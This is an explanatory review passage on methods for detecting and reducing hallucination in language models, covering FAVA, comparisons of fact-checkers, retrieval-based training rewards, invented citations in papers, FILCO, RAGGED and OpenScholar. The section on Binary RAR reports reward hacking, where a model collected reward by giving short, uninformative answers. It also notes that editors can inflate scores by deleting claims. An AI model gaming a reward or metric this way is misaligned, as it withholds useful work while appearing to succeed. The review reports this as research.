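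FAVA's retriever fetches five Wikipedia passages. Its editor, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, reads them alongside the text and writes a corrected version. To train the editor, Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia passages as blog posts, tweets and other genres. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted errors of each type. The roughly 35,000 examples cost about $3,000 to generate. Zhou and colleagues had also trained their token-level detector on inserted errors, but FAVA's training data included the corrections as well.

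FAVA was tested on human-labelled answers from ChatGPT and a larger Llama 2. For finding the right type of error in each sentence, its overall F1 was 48.1% on the ChatGPT answers and 47.2% on the Llama 2 answers. GPT-4 scored 34.2% and 42.5%, but it worked without retrieved passages because adding them would have cost too much. On the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence contained any error, FAVA's F1 was about 80% on both sets, compared with 67.7% and 71.2% for FActScore, a widely used checker that splits a text into small facts and compares each with Wikipedia.

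Part of the difficulty is that annotators disagreed about the labels. Pairs of annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% of the time on its type. FAVA was also weak on invented and unverifiable statements. A checker may need to search far more than five passages to conclude that something does not exist.

Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA's corrections on short biographies and used FActScore to measure the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. The corrections raised this share from 66.7% to 70.0% for ChatGPT's biographies and from 42.5% to 51.8% for those by Alpaca 13B, a weaker model. When ChatGPT edited its own biographies using the same kind of retrieved passages, the share fell to 62.7%. These results show that FAVA improved the text, although an editor can also raise the score by deleting doubtful statements.

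The gain depended on what the retriever found. In a separate comparison on Alpaca's biographies, one passage raised the score by 1.7 points and five raised it by 4.5. Replacing one of the five with the introduction to the person's Wikipedia article raised it by 7.6.

Newer models do much better on FAVA's training data. Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, used part of it as a test and reported an overall F1 of 69.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 79.8% for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that they had trained for the task. o3, which had no special training, was better at correcting errors. It raised the share of supported facts from 34.4% to 92.6%, while Phi-4 raised it to 85.1%. These scores are not comparable with FAVA's own, because the errors were planted rather than natural. Phi-4 had an F1 of 93.6% on invented statements, while FAVA scored 16.7% and 52.2% on its two sets of real answers, possibly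 because planted inventions are easier to spot.

*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025), again with Neubig as a co-author, extended the idea to image descriptions. Its six error types include wrong objects, colours and numbers. One model lists the wrong words, ordinary software marks them in the text, and another model reviews each mark and suggests a replacement. ZINA beat GPT-4o by 15.8 points on a new dataset of about 6,900 descriptions annotated by 211 people. However, the task supplies a human-written description of each image as evidence, which a user with a new photograph would not have.

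### How far to trust automatic checkers

By 2025, researchers had many such checkers but little basis for comparing them. *OpenFactCheck* (2025) attributes this to papers using different test sets and measures, and offers shared software for building checkers and testing them on human-labelled data. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five leading factuality metrics on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and often gave wrong estimates of a system's accuracy.

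Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FASTFACT*, included FacTool in a direct comparison. Each checker gave a set of long answers an overall factuality score, which the researchers compared with a score from human labels:

| Checker | Factuality score | Difference from human score |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.792 | – |
| FASTFACT | 0.780 | −0.012 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | +0.127 |
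| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | +0.195 |

FacTool's score was the furthest from the human one and made the answers look almost perfect, which casts further doubt on using it as a gold standard for ranking chatbots. The comparison has limits, since Wan and colleagues were testing a rival method. The table also doesn't show how many false claims FacTool passed, because the way a checker divides a text into claims can also make its overall score wrong.

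Another drawback of FacTool is the number of searches and model calls it needs. The factual answers in its experiment averaged nearly five claims each. With two searches per claim, plus separate model calls to write the queries and judge the results, one answer takes about nine searches and ten model calls. FASTFACT needs fewer because the model judges each claim as it extracts it, and the software searches only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. FLARE uses a similar rule to decide when to search, and both methods miss errors the model is confident about.

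*FactBench* (2025) introduced another checker, VERIFY, whose verdicts correlated more strongly with human judgements than those of existing methods. Using VERIFY, the researchers found that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was no more factual than the 70-billion version, and sometimes less.

### Checkers as training rewards

A checker can also help train a model. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a model to give text generators feedback on each claim. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler signal, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR).

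During training, the model answers a prompt, and software retrieves relevant passages from web pages that the researchers collected in advance. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with those passages:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer. A single error loses the whole reward. Unlike in Search-R1, "I don't know" earns the full reward. A model could therefore collect the reward by never answering, so the training objective also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model started to write very short, uninformative answers.

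They compared Binary RAR with a reward based on VeriScore, which checks claims one by one and gives partial credit. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence does not support, and for short questions it is the share of wrong answers. AlpacaEval measures general answer quality.

| Training | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval |
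|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both rewards reduced hallucination, but the VeriScore reward made the answers worse in other ways. Partial credit encourages a model to add true but irrelevant statements or to stay vague. Binary RAR mostly removed errors. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%.

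Chen and colleagues measured what the model wrote after training, so their results are stronger evidence of reduced hallucination than FacTool's experiments. They also used different models for the reward and the evaluation, which makes the improvement less likely to reflect the quirks of one checker. Training was two to four times faster when they checked a whole answer at once instead of checking each claim.

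However, the reward does not penalize invented details that no retrieved page mentions, because Qwen3-32B checks only for contradictions. Even after training, the evidence did not support 45.8% of the claims in the biographies. The scores for general ability may also be slightly too high, since Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever one of them fell by more than 10%.

### Invented references in published papers

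FacTool performed best on citations in 2023, but invented references have since become more common in published research. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. It found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 papers from 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences.

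Their method resembles FacTool's citation check. Software extracted about 740,000 references and looked up the titles of those that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference. It allowed for small differences in wording, which FacTool's exact matching did not. The researchers then checked the 2,950 papers with unmatched titles by hand. Only a tenth of these contained an invented reference, so the lookup alone would have wrongly flagged most of them. The lookup was much more reliable for papers with several unmatched titles, and 77% of those with four or more contained an invented reference.

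The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only some references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. An invented reference does not prove that a chatbot wrote it. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may have copied it from a reference manager or from Google Scholar, whose entries can be wrong. FacTool uses Google Scholar as its evidence, so it would accept an invented paper that was listed there. Another approach is to have the model cite only papers that a search has returned, as OpenScholar later did.

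## FILCO, RAGGED and OpenScholar: choosing what the model reads, 2023 to 2026

Citing only papers that a search has returned prevents most invented references, but the answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong text. *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Araki and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens with DPR, a common retriever, on six datasets based on Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the top passage contained the answer for 50.1% of questions, and at least one of the top five did for 74.1%. On the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA, the top passage came from a relevant article 16.7% of the time.

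On Natural Questions, only 2.5% of the words in passages containing the answer matched it. This figure overstates how much of the text is useless, because a two-word answer makes up only 2% of a 100-word passage, and the model needs some of the surrounding words to know what the answer refers to. But the rest of the passage can mislead the model. If a passage about a bridge names its architect, its engineer and the mayor who opened it, a model looking for the architect could pick the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also argue that models trained on imperfect search results learn to copy a name or date from whatever text they receive, even when the answer isn't there.

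Neubig co-authored the paper that proposed FILCO, short for "filter context". The method keeps the useful sentences from the retrieved passages and discards the rest before the model answers.

### How FILCO works

FILCO uses one model to choose sentences and another to answer from them. The first model needs examples of useful sentences to learn from, so Wang and colleagues found them automatically, using training questions with known answers. They tried three ways of picking the best sentence:

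- **String inclusion** picks the first sentence that contains the answer.
- **Word overlap** picks the sentence that shares the most words with the answer, as measured by F1, if the score is above 0.5. In fact-checking, where the answer is only "supports" or "refutes", it compares the sentence with the claim instead.
- **The probability ratio** picks the sentence that most increases the model's probability of giving the right answer.

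The ratio adapts a measure that Neubig and others had developed for machine translation. If *q* is the question, *o* the right answer, *t* the sentence and *M* the probability that the model assigns, the score is:

$$f(t) = \frac{M(o \mid t, q)}{M(o \mid q)}$$

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40 without any passage. Adding "Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927" doubles the probability to 0.80, so that sentence scores 2. "Australia has six states" leaves it at 0.40 and scores 1. "Sydney is the largest city" lowers it to 0.20 and scores 0.5. A score above 1 means the sentence helps, and FILCO would keep the one about Parliament. Scoring sentences this way takes more computation than comparing words, because the model has to process every sentence.

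An example from the paper shows how word overlap can mislead. The false claim to check is that the domestication of the horse began around 2000 BC. The retrieved passage mentions chariot burials from about 2000 BCE as evidence of early transport, then says that domestication probably began around 3500 BCE. Word overlap selects the chariot sentence because it repeats the claim's date, and a model that read only that sentence might accept the claim. The probability ratio selects the sentence about 3500 BCE because it makes "refutes" more likely. String inclusion selects nothing because the word "refutes" does not appear in the passage.

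The best measure depends on the task. Google's FLAN-T5 model reached 95.8% accuracy on the fact-checking dataset FEVER with the probability ratio, 86.4% with word overlap and 80.9% with string inclusion. On Natural Questions, string inclusion did best at 44.7%, compared with 39.9% for the ratio and 30.0% for word overlap.

All three measures require the right answer, which a system does not have when a user asks a new question. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the first model to take a question and its retrieved passages and output the sentence that the chosen measure had picked. They trained the second model to answer the question from that sentence. In use, the second model receives the first model's output instead of the full passages.

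### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested FILCO with a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The main experiments used only the top passage for each question. The table shows how many more points the models scored with FILCO than with the whole passage.

| Dataset | Task | Score | Gain, FLAN-T5 | Gain, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Short answers | Exact match | 4.3 | 8.6 |
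| TriviaQA | Short answers | Exact match | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop questions | Word-overlap F1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| ELI5 | Long explanations | Word-overlap F1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | Accuracy | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversation | Word-overlap F1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Average | | | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The gains vary widely, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. TriviaQA has about 11,300 test questions, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is roughly 0.6 points, three times the gain with Llama 2. The small gains on HotpotQA are unsurprising, because a single passage seldom contains all the facts a multi-hop question requires.

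Filtering also shortened the second model's input by 44% to 64%. The total saving is smaller because the first model still reads every passage in full.

With five passages instead of one, there was more irrelevant text to remove. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with FLAN-T5 and compared FILCO with a filter that kept or dropped whole passages:

| Dataset | Unfiltered | Filtered by passage | Filtered by sentence (FILCO) |
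|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 47.6 | 52.9 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| HotpotQA | 61.5 | 62.3 | 65.0 |
| ELI5 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| FEVER | 88.0 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 64.8 | 64.6 | 66.0 |

The 14.2-point gain on Natural Questions is far too large to be chance, but gains on the other datasets were much smaller. There, FILCO scored 1.2 to 3.8 points higher than unfiltered text and at most 2.7 points higher than the passage filter. The first model had learned its task well, since scores were never more than 0.8 points higher when Wang and colleagues used the known answers to choose the sentences.

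Even with FILCO's filtering, extra passages lowered scores on FEVER and Wizard of Wikipedia. The FEVER score fell from 94.2% with one passage to 91.4% with five. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lower-ranked passages were of poorer quality.

These experiments support the claim that filtering improves answers, but they are weaker evidence about hallucination. Wang and colleagues name hallucination as a problem that irrelevant passages cause, but they did not count false or unsupported statements. Exact match does not distinguish an invented answer from one that the model copied from the wrong sentence. Word overlap is even less informative, because "The bridge opened in 1932" shares four of its five words with "The bridge opened in 1937".

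The most relevant result is that FILCO improved answers whether or not the top passage was useful. The gains on questions with useless passages suggest that the model copied fewer wrong details from them and so made fewer false statements. But a filter can also cause errors. If it keeps the sentence about chariots and drops the one about 3500 BCE, the second model receives only one side of the conflicting evidence.

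The results also may not carry over to other settings. All six datasets draw on Wikipedia, and Wang and colleagues advise testing the method before using it in specialised fields. They trained both models for these tasks, whereas many later systems give retrieved text to a general-purpose model without further training.

### RAGGED: which models irrelevant text distracts

FILCO's results suggest giving the model less text, but some earlier research had found that more passages always helped. *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) investigated this disagreement by varying the retriever, the number of passages and the model that reads them. Neubig and Zhiruo Wang, FILCO's lead author, were co-authors. The paper introduced measures of stability (how steady a model's score stays as the number of passages changes) and scalability (how much the model benefits from additional passages).

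The 2024 preprint of *RAGGED* describes tests of eight models with up to 50 passages per question. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. The models followed two patterns:

- **Improvement, then a plateau.** GPT-3.5 and two FLAN models generally improved until they had at least ten passages, then held steady. On biomedical questions, the FLAN models levelled off after one passage.
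- **An early peak, then a decline.** Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku did best with fewer than five passages. The Llama models beat their own scores without retrieval only when they had five passages or fewer, and Claude Haiku consistently did worse with passages than without them.

A longer input limit did not protect a model from distraction. Claude Haiku could accept 200,000 tokens, the most of any model in the test, yet it never benefited from more than one passage. Halving Llama 2's limit from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens made little difference on Wikipedia questions.

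Failed searches did not fully explain the decline. Hsia and colleagues looked separately at questions for which the retriever had found a correct passage. On Natural Questions, the Llama models and Claude Haiku still fell below their no-retrieval scores when they were also given enough other passages. GPT-3.5 and the FLAN models stayed above theirs, although irrelevant text lowered their scores too.

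Part of the decline may reflect how the models worded their answers. Hsia and colleagues scored answers by word-overlap F1, which penalises extra words. If the reference answer is one word, a correct six-word sentence containing it has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.29. The prompt asked for a short phrase, but a model that wrote longer answers when given passages would score lower even if its answers were just as accurate.

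The 2025 paper concludes that whether retrieval helps depends mainly on how robust the model is to irrelevant text. Better retrievers, different prompts and rerankers, which reorder passages by relevance, changed the scores but not the basic patterns. Filtering should therefore help most when a model's scores fall as passages are added. Models whose scores level off have less to gain, but the gain can still be large. In FILCO, filtering five Natural Questions passages raised FLAN-T5's score by 14.2 points, even though larger FLAN models were among the most robust in RAGGED. Even a model that keeps improving with more passages can do better if it reads only the relevant sentences.

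### Are newer models still distracted?

Later studies mostly agree that adding passages helps only up to a point, but they disagree about what happens after that. Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 2,000 questions from each of three datasets. Five to ten documents worked best, and adding more changed the results little. Models built for very long inputs can get worse as the number of passages grows, and a stronger retriever can make the decline steeper.

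Zhao and colleagues also found that even when the models received only correct documents, retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one in up to 12.6% of all cases, because the models misread the documents or used them badly. Filtering cannot solve this problem. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, retrieval helped even when it found only a small share of the right documents, but on TriviaQA, whose questions concern more familiar facts, it had to find nearly all of them to help.

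*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard and uses documents from realistic searches instead of deliberately misleading ones. A model counts as robust if it does at least as well with retrieval as without it, adding documents never makes it worse, and the order of the documents does not matter. The failures Zhao and colleagues found with correct documents would count against a model on the first condition.

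The clearest recent example of answers getting worse with more passages comes from a small, old model. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) gave FLAN-T5-base between two and five passages for each of 500 questions. As the number of passages increased, the share of questions for which the search found the right source rose from 72.6% to 83.4%. But the F1 score for answers rose from 0.51 with two passages to 0.54 with three, then fell to 0.43 with more.

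Distraction may not be the whole explanation. The software cut off inputs at 512 tokens, and inputs with five passages averaged 470. The question came after the passages in the prompt, so some of the longest inputs may have lost part of it. The experiment is also weak evidence about models that can read hundreds of pages.

These comparisons show that a longer input limit does not by itself prevent distraction. By late 2026, newer models had replaced all the ones tested, so the results do not measure how much a filter like FILCO would help the best current models.

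### OpenScholar: answers from scientific papers

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) answers research questions by selecting passages from a much larger collection. It draws on 45 million open-access papers, divided into about 234 million passages. Neubig was one of 25 authors, so the system is less closely tied to his group than FILCO or RAGGED.

The system searches this collection, the Semantic Scholar database and the web, and can retrieve 100 to 1,000 candidate passages. A reranker then reads each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. The ranking also accounts for how often other papers cite the source, and the system keeps at most three passages from any one paper. For questions that require several papers, the answering model receives the ten best passages. Unlike FILCO, OpenScholar does not remove sentences from the passages it selects.

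OpenScholar's model drafts an answer with citations and writes up to three comments on how to improve it. If a comment identifies missing information, the model also writes a new search query. It revises the answer after each comment, then checks that the passages support its scientific claims and adds any missing citations. FLARE also searches again during writing, but it does so when token probabilities are low, rather than in response to written comments on a complete draft. Revision does not always improve the answer. When Asai and colleagues used this process to generate training data, the judging model chose the first draft about 20% of the time.

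They tested the system on 100 computer science questions and other tasks. Citation F1 combines the share of statements with adequate citations and the share of citations that are relevant and needed.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary retrieval | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar, specially trained 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
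| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary retrieval | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| PaperQA2, another literature-review system | 45.6 | 48.0 |

OpenScholar scored higher than ordinary retrieval on both measures, but the comparison does not separate the effects of better passages, self-feedback and the final citation check. Special training also contributed to the 8B model's results. PaperQA2 matched that model's citation score here and beat it on two of the three other sets of multi-paper questions. Asai and colleagues had to run PaperQA2 without paywalled papers, which may have lowered its scores.

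"Correctness" also covers more than factual accuracy. An OpenAI model graded the answers, and 40% of the score depended on general qualities such as length, expertise and use of citations. The other 60% depended on whether the answer included points that experts had listed in advance.

Without retrieval, GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of the papers it cited. FacTool could only detect such references after the model had written them. OpenScholar largely prevents them by linking its citations to passages that the search has returned. But a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it, and citation scores below 50 show that this problem remained common.

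Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with 108 written by experts, who had spent nearly an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the experts' answers 70% of the time, the 8B version 51% of the time and GPT-4o without retrieval 32% of the time. Asai and colleagues attribute the preference for OpenScholar partly to its wider coverage, so the ratings do not show that its answers contained fewer errors.

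*Nature* has since accepted the paper, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), a statement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped build the system. OpenScholar led to the report-writing tool in Asta, the institute's research assistant. A newer system, DR Tulu, extends the approach to longer reports by searching in several steps.
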